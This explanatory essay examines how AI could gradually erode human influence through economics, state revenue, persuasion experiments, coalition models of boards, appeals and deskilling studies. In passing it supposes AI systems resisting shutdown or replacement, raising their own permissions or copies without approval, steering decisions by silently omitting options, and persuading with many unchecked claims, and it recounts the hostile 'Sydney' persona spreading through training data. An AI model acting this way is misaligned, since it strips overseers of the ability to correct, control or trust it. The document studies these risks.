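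The bigger problem with relying on ownership is that it is a legal claim, worth something only while a state enforces it. Shareholders who can't follow what their companies do may also collect dividends without controlling those companies. So whether owning capital protects people's influence depends largely on whether they keep their influence over the state.

### Taxes, soldiers and law

Governments also need people. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues add that states had reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. They say investment in education and the rule of law played a substantial part in South Korea's and Taiwan's transitions from autocracy to democracy.

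AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, a government can tax the companies that run them and has less reason to care whether its citizens are skilled and productive. If machines do most of the policing and fighting, it no longer has to worry that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Better surveillance might also let it stop protests before they begin. And if AI drafts and interprets the law, fewer officials can decide that a rule makes no sense in a particular case.

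Governments have their own reasons to replace soldiers and officials with AI. A state that keeps people in these jobs may fall behind rivals that make the switch. Rulers may also prefer AI officials, which won't take bribes or build a following of their own if the rulers can control them.

### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate what happens when a government needs its citizens less. A rentier state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Its rulers can keep taxes low and pay the elites and the army to stay loyal. Some governments have come close to replacing their taxpayers with oil revenue, though none has yet done so with AI.

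Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe many hundreds of books and articles, much of this work linking oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that the methods behind these findings don't adequately separate oil from the other differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark. When they followed countries over time instead, they found that growing dependence on resources was not associated with less democracy.

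In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. With a stricter definition of an oil producer, the difference was fivefold.

Andersen and Ross's proposed explanation is that a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when a wave of nationalisations and new contracts gave the revenue to the states. The change is hard to see in data going back to 1800, because they combine about 175 years in which governments mostly didn't capture oil profits with about 30 in which they did.

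If the same holds for AI, the effect will depend on who gets the profits. A country whose AI services come from foreign companies it can't tax won't become a rentier state, and its government will still depend on ordinary taxpayers. The oil evidence is mostly about autocracies that failed to become democratic, so it supports the claim that AI revenue could keep existing autocrats in power better than the claim that it would undermine established democracies.

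The theory may also exaggerate how passive people become. According to an article by the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in 2010 spread to many states known mainly for their oil and showed that people there were not simply trading freedom for subsidies. But the rulers of those states still needed human soldiers and police, who could change sides. Oil removes a government's dependence on taxpayers, but AI might also remove its dependence on soldiers and clerks, in which case the comparison with oil states understates the danger.

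### AI as producer, filter and audience

Culture has always depended on people to create ideas, pass them on and take an interest in them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a kind of evolution. Recipes and methods of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that adopted them, and communities with very harmful customs tended to lose out to others.

AI can now take each of these human roles. It produces songs, pictures and essays, and it filters what people see by recommending and summarising. It is also becoming an audience, since AI systems read much of what people publish and developers train new systems on it. An idea could then spread because machines reproduce it easily, even if it doesn't benefit people.

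In early 2023, a volatile and sometimes hostile character called "Sydney" emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later systems. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the case shows how a pattern can persist in culture partly because AI systems are good at repeating it.

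### Experiments on AI persuasion

Persuasion is another kind of cultural work that people have had to do themselves. A campaign that needs a thousand volunteers has to find a thousand people willing to support it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could replace skilled persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

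In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift caused by the humans, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
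|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

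The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers restricted it to roughly human message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The restriction also cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at noticing a persuader's false claims.

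In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

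The experiments are strong evidence that AI can replace skilled persuaders in text conversations between strangers, but much weaker evidence that it can change minds for long. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the study didn't test that. The participants had also agreed to take part for pay, while a voter can close the chat window.

Even so, the findings support the dependence argument, because a party with plenty of money and few members could now canvass a whole country and would have less need to win committed supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues expect influence to go to whoever can use the best systems, or to the companies that build those systems and decide which positions they argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities compete with richer rivals.

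### How losses spread and remedies shift the burden

The economy, the state and culture can keep one another in check. States regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. But the same influence can also spread harm between them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this harm can reinforce itself, as when an AI company's lobbying wins lighter regulation, which raises its profits and lets it spend more on lobbying.

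Researchers disagree about where the process would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. The paper says recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites only one work, from 2014, as evidence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes people losing economic and political influence together. In its account, governments respond to visible emergencies while people's economic role slowly shrinks, and elected representatives approve recommendations that nobody can understand. Both accounts are conjectures, and neither establishes the order of events.

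A remedy in one domain can also create a weakness in another. Suppose the city taxes its automated bus company and pays the former drivers a generous income. The drivers are no longer poor, but the city no longer needs their work or taxes, and they depend on payments that a hostile council could cut. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's economic security now depends entirely on keeping the state on their side. Similarly, a government that polices AI-made content to protect culture gains power over what its citizens believe.

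This isn't a good argument against redistribution, since without it the drivers would be poor as well as weak. People who depend on the state can also still have political power. Many pensioners live largely on state payments, and politicians court them because they vote. But their countries still need the work and taxes of younger people, so their example doesn't show what would happen if the state no longer needed anyone's work or taxes.

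*Why do we need social singularity?* objects more broadly that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People do organise, and may do so well before the harm arrives because they expect it. The paper borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

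Opposition could change the outcome, as the objection says, but its chances of success depend on timing. Strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still need people. In the wage model, workers are doing better than ever during that period and have the least reason to complain. By the time wages fall, they have lost much of their leverage. Opposition is therefore most likely to succeed if people act on a forecast, before most of them have been hurt.

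### Faithful advisers and AI that people can switch off

People might avoid slowly losing influence if they had good enough advice. An AI adviser that faithfully served its user could warn a minister or a voter that this was happening and suggest what to do. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates, which would represent people's interests, as one possible remedy.

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), an interim summary of a research project, assumes that researchers have learned how to build AI systems that shut down when asked and broadly do what their users want. It argues that humanity could still permanently lose any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and describes eight ways this could happen.

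Whether AI systems can be shut down depends partly on the people who hold the off-switch. A dictator with an automated army might be the only person able to switch it off. Other people might willingly give up the ability to switch off their AI systems because they have grown attached to them, believe that switching them off is wrong, or fear that a rival will trick them into doing so. A legislature could also grant AI systems a right not to be shut down and protect that right with a constitutional clause that nobody can amend.

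Competition is the most direct challenge to the idea that faithful AI advisers would keep people in control. Suppose two shipping companies run almost entirely on AI, and both boards would like to take back some control. Each board's AI adviser truthfully warns that the company will go bankrupt if it acts alone, so both boards leave the AI in charge. Each adviser has served its own board well, but the boards needed an agreement with each other to take back control safely.

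The post accepts that automated organisations could exist indefinitely without permanent disempowerment, as long as people could still agree to shut them down. GideonF suggests that people may never become good enough at making such agreements. That is the weakest part of the argument, because advisers this capable might also be very good at negotiating and enforcing agreements. Another of the eight routes relies on competition producing AI systems that resist being switched off, which largely abandons the original assumption.

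In a comment on the post, David Manheim raised a version of the objection that people can't lose control they never had. He wrote that democratic majorities already can't reliably force a company to turn off a data centre, and that so far this has little to do with AI. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that he too tends to see the process as a continuation of older trends, but that his co-author David Duvenaud would stress that things change once people become redundant. History, including the record of oil states, should be a reasonable guide to what AI will do if Krueger is right, but it may be a poor one if Duvenaud is right, because every government and economy in that record still needed people.

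## How decisions pass from people to AI inside institutions

A hospital could keep its nine-member board, the rule that any five members can pass a motion, and the monthly meetings, while AI takes over most of the board's decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) modelled this kind of change mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, an American research institute. They used social choice theory, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes as the study of how to turn voters' conflicting preferences into a compromise.

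### Decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. On the nine-member hospital board, any group of five or more is decisive. A decisive coalition is minimal if it can no longer decide when any one member leaves. The board's minimal coalitions are the 126 possible groups of exactly five members.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The first is the distribution of decisive coalitions, which for the board means which groups can settle a decision and how evenly the members share in them. Each member starts out in 70 of the 126 minimal coalitions. The second is the size of the minimal coalitions, here five members. The third is their composition, or how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux say the metrics fit many kinds of decision-making, so researchers could use them to compare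 institutions and to notice when people start losing influence faster.

### Removing people and adding AI

The model has three pathways through which people lose influence. In one, human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. Suppose the hospital hands routine business to software and cuts its board from nine members to five, with three votes needed to pass a motion. The minimal coalitions shrink from five members to three, and their number falls from 126 to 10. The coalitions are still entirely human, so someone who looked only at the mix of people and AI in them would miss the change.

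The Dutch government used automated systems to track welfare benefits with minimal human intervention. According to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, this led to more than 20,000 families being falsely accused of fraud and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. People had lost influence over individual welfare decisions, but they could still hold the government responsible for those decisions.

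In the second pathway, AI enfranchisement, AI systems become members of the deciding group. In the table below, which is an illustration and not from RAND, AI systems replace the hospital's board members one at a time, and the five-vote rule stays the same. The last column assumes that the AI members always vote together and that each person's vote is an independent coin toss.

| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed minimal coalitions | All-AI minimal coalitions | How often the AI members get their way |
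|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 56 | 70 | 0 | 64% |
| 2 | 21 | 105 | 0 | 77% |
| 3 | 6 | 120 | 0 | 89% |
| 4 | 1 | 125 | 0 | 97% |
| 5 | 0 | 125 | 1 | 100% |

In a nine-member body that decides by majority vote, the first AI seat eliminates more than half of the all-human coalitions that could pass a motion, though the AI member has no more power than any other member. The fifth AI seat eliminates only one such coalition, but it matters most in law. With four AI seats, the five remaining people can still pass a motion if they all agree. Once a fifth seat goes to an AI, the AI members can decide alone, and the four remaining people can neither pass nor block a motion.

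In practice, people could lose most of their influence earlier. Four AI members who vote together lose only when all five people oppose them. The coin-toss assumption may understate how often that happens, since real board members talk to one another and could unite against the AI. It is more plausible that the AI members would vote together, at least if they all run on the same model. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. If the AI members came from rival developers and often disagreed, people could still cast the deciding votes on a board with five AI seats.

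It can also be unclear whether a seat belongs to a person or an AI system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) imagines a digital proxy that knows a citizen's political preferences and votes for her in real time. *Generative AI voting* (2026) considers AI assistants that represent people who would otherwise abstain, and concludes that fair methods of collective choice are resilient to the models' biases and inconsistencies. That is reassuring about the results of such votes, but it doesn't establish who made the decision. A voter who can inspect and correct her proxy arguably still holds the vote, but one who never checks what it does holds it only formally.

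### Control of the agenda

In the third pathway, AI agenda control, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, a RAND interview from June 2026, Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three because people wouldn't know about the options AI had excluded.

Suppose the hospital board is entirely human and can afford one new project. An AI planning system screens three proposals and sends the board two. The members rank the proposals as follows:

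| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Maternity ward | Stroke unit | Mental health clinic |
| Three | Stroke unit | Mental health clinic | Maternity ward |
| Three | Mental health clinic | Maternity ward | Stroke unit |

If the planning system leaves out the clinic, the maternity ward beats the stroke unit. If it leaves out the maternity ward, the stroke unit beats the clinic, and if it leaves out the stroke unit, the clinic beats the maternity ward. Each vote is six to three. The system can therefore determine which option wins by choosing which one to leave out, even though it has no vote. The winner always has a two-thirds majority, and each of the 126 minimal winning coalitions still consists only of people.

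The board can't fully solve this problem by adopting a better voting rule. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains that no voting rule is perfect when there are three or more options. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) traces such impossibility results to the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet and the economist Kenneth Arrow.

The example depends on the members being evenly divided. If seven of them ranked the stroke unit first, the planning system could prevent its selection only by leaving it off the shortlist, and somebody would probably ask why it was missing. Members can also limit the system's power by proposing their own projects. Agenda control isn't new, since human officials have long drawn up shortlists. It becomes more dangerous if members stop asking what other options existed, or if nobody outside the system knows.

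People could also decide together what the system may leave out. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses social choice theory to study how a society could agree on a pre-selection that excludes only indefensible options. The hospital board might vote on grounds for rejecting a proposal, such as danger to patients, and require the system to pass on everything else. The system would still have to judge which proposals were dangerous, but it could no longer reject the clinic just because it scored slightly lower than the others.

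Agenda control can also begin long before a meeting. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* points out that a system's priorities are fixed during design and authorisation, while residents complain to elected officials after they see what the system has done. For example, a city council might debate individual school closures when the important choice was how heavily its planning software should weigh cost against travel time.

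### A single decisive coalition

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Any group that can settle a decision must then include the whole coalition, so each member has a veto and nobody outside it can affect the outcome. If the coalition consists of one AI system, people have no formal influence left.

Some harmless arrangements have almost the same structure. If the nine people on the hospital board decided that they must all agree, their only minimal coalition would also be all nine of them, but each member would have gained a veto rather than lost influence. This matches the end state only if deadlock doesn't count as a choice. If keeping things as they are is one of the options, any single member can secure it by refusing to agree.

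The number of minimal coalitions can also stay the same when people lose every vote. Suppose AI systems fill all nine seats and the five-vote rule remains. There are still 126 minimal coalitions, so by this measure the board is as far from the end state as it was at the beginning. It reaches the end state only if the nine AI systems are identical and we count them as one decider.

Composition distinguishes these cases, which is a good reason to include it. It must be read with the other two metrics, because a hospital whose chairman decides everything alone also has an entirely human coalition, even though the other eight members have lost their influence, in this case to a person instead of to AI. Moon and Boudreaux present the end state as a target for monitoring how far a society is from irreversible loss, but in these examples the number of minimal coalitions alone would measure that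 distance poorly.

### What counting votes leaves out

Coalitions describe who has the power to decide under the rules, but people often don't use that power. Boudreaux says he lays out his own ideas before he consults an AI model, because he worries he'll tend to accept whatever it gives him. If five of the hospital's nine board members always follow their AI adviser, the adviser has as much power as five AI members would, even though the minutes record nine human votes.

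This matters because many governments rely on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what an AI system produces. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says this is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government use of AI. But FedScoop notes that a reviewer can meet such a requirement without the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. In a count of people in decisive coalitions, that reviewer would count as much as one who could challenge it. To correct the count, researchers would need some way to tell whether reviewers agree with the system or just defer to it.

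Coalitions also leave out people and companies whose power doesn't come from a vote. The supplier of the hospital's planning system may influence the board more than any member does. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* describes authority moving through procurement contracts, agreements on access to models, and default settings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) gives an example of how a design choice creates power. Users can't take months of conversations and corrections to another firm's system, which makes it harder to leave. The commentary also calls a world dominated by the most advanced models authoritarian in structure, whatever the intentions of the firms that run them. That claim is too strong, since firms compete and governments can regulate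 them.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* argues that collective decisions arise throughout the development of a machine-learning system, and that researchers can analyse them using social choice theory. Such an analysis might show that people can vote on a hospital's projects but not on the data or objectives of the system that screens those projects.

Finally, a coalition count treats every decision as equally important and leaves out anyone without a vote. The board needs five votes whether it is repainting the car park or closing the emergency department, and the patients have no vote on either. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* notes that social choice theory can't settle who ought to have a vote.

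Many people think that those who bear the consequences of a decision should make it. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Yet 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part in a community decision if AI sent them a personal report on how the decision would affect their household. They want people to decide with information from AI, but whoever writes the report can influence which options seem worth considering.

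### Appeals that make delegation look legitimate

Patients have no vote on a hospital's board, but the hospital might let them appeal against its decisions. Appeals can correct mistakes and make people more willing to accept decisions that go against them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites Tom Tyler's view that acceptance depends on whether people feel they are heard, treated neutrally and with respect, and given explanations they can understand. An institution could therefore win acceptance by making people feel heard, even if it rarely changes its decisions.

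*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that appeals can speed up the loss of human influence, through a process it calls "legitimacy laundering". An institution opens a formal channel for objections and lists them in a public register. People trust the institution because they see auditors reviewing their complaints, and the institution uses that trust to delegate more to AI. People don't notice that the auditors are AI systems and that hardly any appeals succeed. The paper adds that an AI decision can seem more legitimate than an official's because the system appears objective, and that this appearance is most persuasive when the subject is too complex for people to check.

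The mechanism is plausible, but the paper offers it as a concept and doesn't test it on real appeals. Its simulations also give some reason to doubt the claim that appeals speed up the loss, because registers of objections and similar measures delay the point at which people can't recover their capacity to govern from about 18 years to about 25. A low success rate for appeals could also mean that the system makes few mistakes.

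The argument may also underestimate how well people can oversee decision-makers who know more than they do. Courts and legislatures already oversee expert government agencies. A judge can find that an agency ignored evidence about a bridge's safety without knowing how to design one. Caputo (2025) draws on administrative law, which governs those agencies, to work out when people should delegate the governance of AI to AI and when they should stay involved.

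Several works try to separate useful appeals from empty ones. The test in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* is whether an affected person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives its highest rating only to channels people demonstrably use, and a lower rating to channels that exist formally but are hard to use for lack of information or resources.

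Governments may also keep track of their own AI systems before they give the public any power to object to them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) calls this "visibility-first governance". Rules that help the state identify which AI systems it runs and who is responsible for them are already in force. Rules that would let an affected person learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge it and have it corrected are still advisory, proposed or nonexistent.

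Even a person who can appeal may not know enough to win. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information enough to start a review from information enough to overturn a decision. For example, a patient might get a review if she learns that she would have been higher on the waiting list had she lived in another district. To win, she might also need to know why the system considers districts and how the doctor who made the final decision used its recommendation.

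AI can also control which options people consider during an appeal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes a system in which participants can flag any clause of an AI-written text that misrepresents what they said. Each person gets at least three challenges per round, and unresolved disputes go to human facilitators, who can veto any output. But when participants ask for different wording, the AI writes the two or three alternatives. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which considers AI agents as editors of scientific research, recommends independent appeals but warns that the mechanisms meant to govern authority can themselves become tools of capture.

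Coalitions also show who can reverse a decision. Suppose any two of the three people on the hospital's appeals panel can overturn a ruling. The minimal coalitions, meaning the smallest groups that can overturn it, are the three possible pairs of people. If an AI auditor must first certify that an appeal has merit, every minimal coalition includes the auditor, and even all three people together can't overturn a ruling without it.

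## When delegation becomes hard to reverse

A hospital board can vote at any meeting to stop using AI to read its scans, but the hospital may no longer have anyone who can read them. Reversibility is people's ability, in practice and not only in law, to take back what they have delegated. It can shrink year by year even if the contract, the off-switch and the board's voting rules stay the same.

### Four obstacles to going back

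Researchers have studied lost skills more than any other obstacle. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decline of an acquired skill through sustained disuse. A radiologist who is out of practice could in principle recover the skill by practising again, but that wouldn't work for a department whose radiologists have all retired. *When Not to Automate* (2026) points out that organisations can't rebuild tacit, unwritten knowledge on demand. People may lose the ability to judge the work as well as to do it, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), and juniors have fewer cases to learn from if AI takes the routine ones.

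Systems also become slow and expensive to remove. Suppose the hospital has rebuilt its booking, billing and patient records around the AI scan reader. Even with a full staff of radiologists, removing the system would take months of work and a lot of money. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) calls a decision irreversible when the physical, strategic, legal, financial or political costs of reversing it would be very high. By that definition, whether a decision is reversible can depend on how much money the hospital has.

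A hospital with enough staff and money might still be unable to return work from AI to people because its rivals won't. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and AI, warns that organisations under productivity pressure "ratchet delegation upward". It recommends making it routine to return work to people, so that nobody is embarrassed to do it. This may help inside one organisation, but it wouldn't help GideonF's two shipping companies, each of which would go bankrupt if it alone returned work to people.

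Finally, a person, company or AI system may refuse to give up control. A supplier might withhold the hospital's data, a ruler might hold the only off-switch for an automated army, or an AI system might resist being replaced. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* singles out systems that can increase their own permissions, capability or number of copies without outside approval. Practice, money and agreements between rivals don't solve this problem, because people would need enough power to overrule whoever is refusing.

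When Klarna changed its mind about replacing customer service staff with AI, its main obstacle was the cost of hiring, since plenty of people could still do the job. A country trying to take back its tax system from AI after thirty years might face all four obstacles.

### A worked example of hysteresis

Hysteresis means that the conditions needed to reverse a change differ from the conditions that caused it. Suppose a hospital's radiologists score 100 on a measure of quality and an AI system scores 105, so the hospital delegates the scans to the AI. The radiologists stop practising, and their skill falls by 5% a year. Later the AI's score drops to 90, perhaps because it handles images from new scanners badly. The table shows the hospital's position depending on how many years after delegation the drop comes.

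| Years since delegation | Radiologists' score | AI's score after the drop | Better reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | Radiologists |
| 1 | 95 | 90 | Radiologists |
| 2 | 90.3 | 90 | Radiologists, barely |
| 3 | 85.7 | 90 | AI |
| 4 | 81.5 | 90 | AI |
| 5 | 77.4 | 90 | AI |

After five years, the AI scores 90. The radiologists would beat it at their old level of 100, but they now score only about 77. The hospital delegated the scans because the AI scored above 100, and it will take them back only if the AI falls below about 77. If the AI scores between 77 and 100, a hospital that delegated five years ago should keep using it this year, even though a hospital that never delegated should keep its radiologists.

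Nobody makes an obvious mistake in this example. The hospital picks the better reader every year, but its scans end up being read at 90 when they could have been read at 100.

The hospital can still go back to using radiologists if it accepts worse readings for the first few years. If radiologists who return to work regain five points a year, they would overtake the AI after about two and a half years, and after about five years the gains would have made up for the worse readings at the start. A hospital that plans ten years ahead should therefore go back, but managers who answer for this year's results probably won't. The hospital could also protect patients by having the radiologists retrain on old scans while the AI continues to read new ones, though it would then be paying for both.

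The hospital might recover more easily if the AI failed completely than if it became mediocre. After a complete failure, the hospital would have to use its radiologists, however rusty, and they would get back into practice. But a mediocre AI could still be better than radiologists who haven't done the work for years, so the hospital would have a reason to keep using it.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes a related problem that automation researchers have discussed since the 1980s. The more reliable an AI system is, the fewer chances people have to practise their own skills, and the less prepared they are when it fails unexpectedly.

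### Endoscopists before and after AI

The 5% a year in the example is an assumption, and there is little evidence on how fast professional skills fade. In the best-known study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish endoscopy centres that began using AI to detect polyps at the end of 2021. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

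Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Something other than lost skill could explain at least part of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. The number of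 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

The Polish doctors also never stopped using AI, so the study can't show whether their performance would have recovered. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

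| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that gain didn't last.

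Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear after people stop using AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the Polish doctors' habits had changed more than their skill had declined, and a change in habits should be easier to reverse. The Norwegian trial is inconclusive. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase, and on average the group had gained more than a year of experience by then, which could hide a loss. Among the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp.

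Other evidence is thin. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues describe, doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI came into use. A commentary on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring, but again the doctors may simply have improved with experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

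### Trials of learning with AI help

Researchers have done more experiments on people who are learning something new. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or with no AI. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in an exam taken without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the AI designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm.

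*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Liu and colleagues, reports trials in which people did worse than others on fraction problems once they lost their AI assistant. In the first trial, 354 people were assigned to work on 12 problems with or without GPT-5, and then all took the same test alone. Across all the trials, which had 1,222 participants, the harm was concentrated among people who asked the AI for solutions instead of hints, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes.

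That review also covers three trials with other kinds of learners. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned it without AI, and didn't finish significantly faster. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. But Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised their 211 participants' scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

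How people use AI may explain the disagreement. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the people who asked the assistant for explanations gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, has the same weakness, because participants chose whether to ask for AI help. Those who had asked later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't.

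Delegation is harder to reverse when people never learned a skill than when they have lost it. A radiologist who used to read scans well can practise, and her old test results will show that she has declined. A trainee who never learned to read them has no earlier results for comparison, so the hospital may not notice that he lacks the skill until his older colleagues have left.

### From individual skills to whole societies

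None of these studies measures whether a society could take back what it delegated. The longest gap between AI use and an unaided test in the learning trials was 45 days, and the Polish study covered six months. The studies tested single skills in people who could go back to working without AI whenever the researchers asked.

A society can also keep a skill that most of its members have lost. Few people can set a broken leg, but a country needs only enough doctors who can, and enough teachers to train more. So even if every AI user got worse at fractions, the country might still be able to do its own accounts. But a country could lose the ability to run a tax office, even if each remaining official stayed as capable as ever, because nobody had hired or trained new ones for twenty years. To detect that kind of loss, researchers would need to track staffing, training and working procedures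 as well as test scores.

Park, Kim and Han (2026) try to bridge the gap with a formal model in *The enrichment paradox*. In the model, H is people's capability, D is the share of tasks they delegate, and K is the AI's capability. H and D are both between 0 and 1.

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do, faster if they already know something, and forget at rate β as they delegate. In the second, people delegate more when AI is better than they are (with strength γ) and when others delegate (with strength δ). If δ is large enough, they will delegate even to a system slightly worse than themselves.

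The model has two stable outcomes when AI is less capable than a fully skilled person. People either keep all their capability and delegate nothing, or lose all of it and delegate everything. Once capability is nearly zero, removing the AI restores little of it for a very long time, because under the model's first equation a person with no skill left relearns about 25 times more slowly than someone with half their skill.

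Park and colleagues expect average human capability to fall sharply at an AI capability (K) of about 0.85, rather than decline steadily. In simulations, it stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, but is 0.59 when K is 0.85 and 0.16 when K is 0.90. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) makes a similar, untested prediction about individuals, and says a linear decline would refute it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents another model in which skill and delegation affect each other, so people's early choices can influence where they end up.

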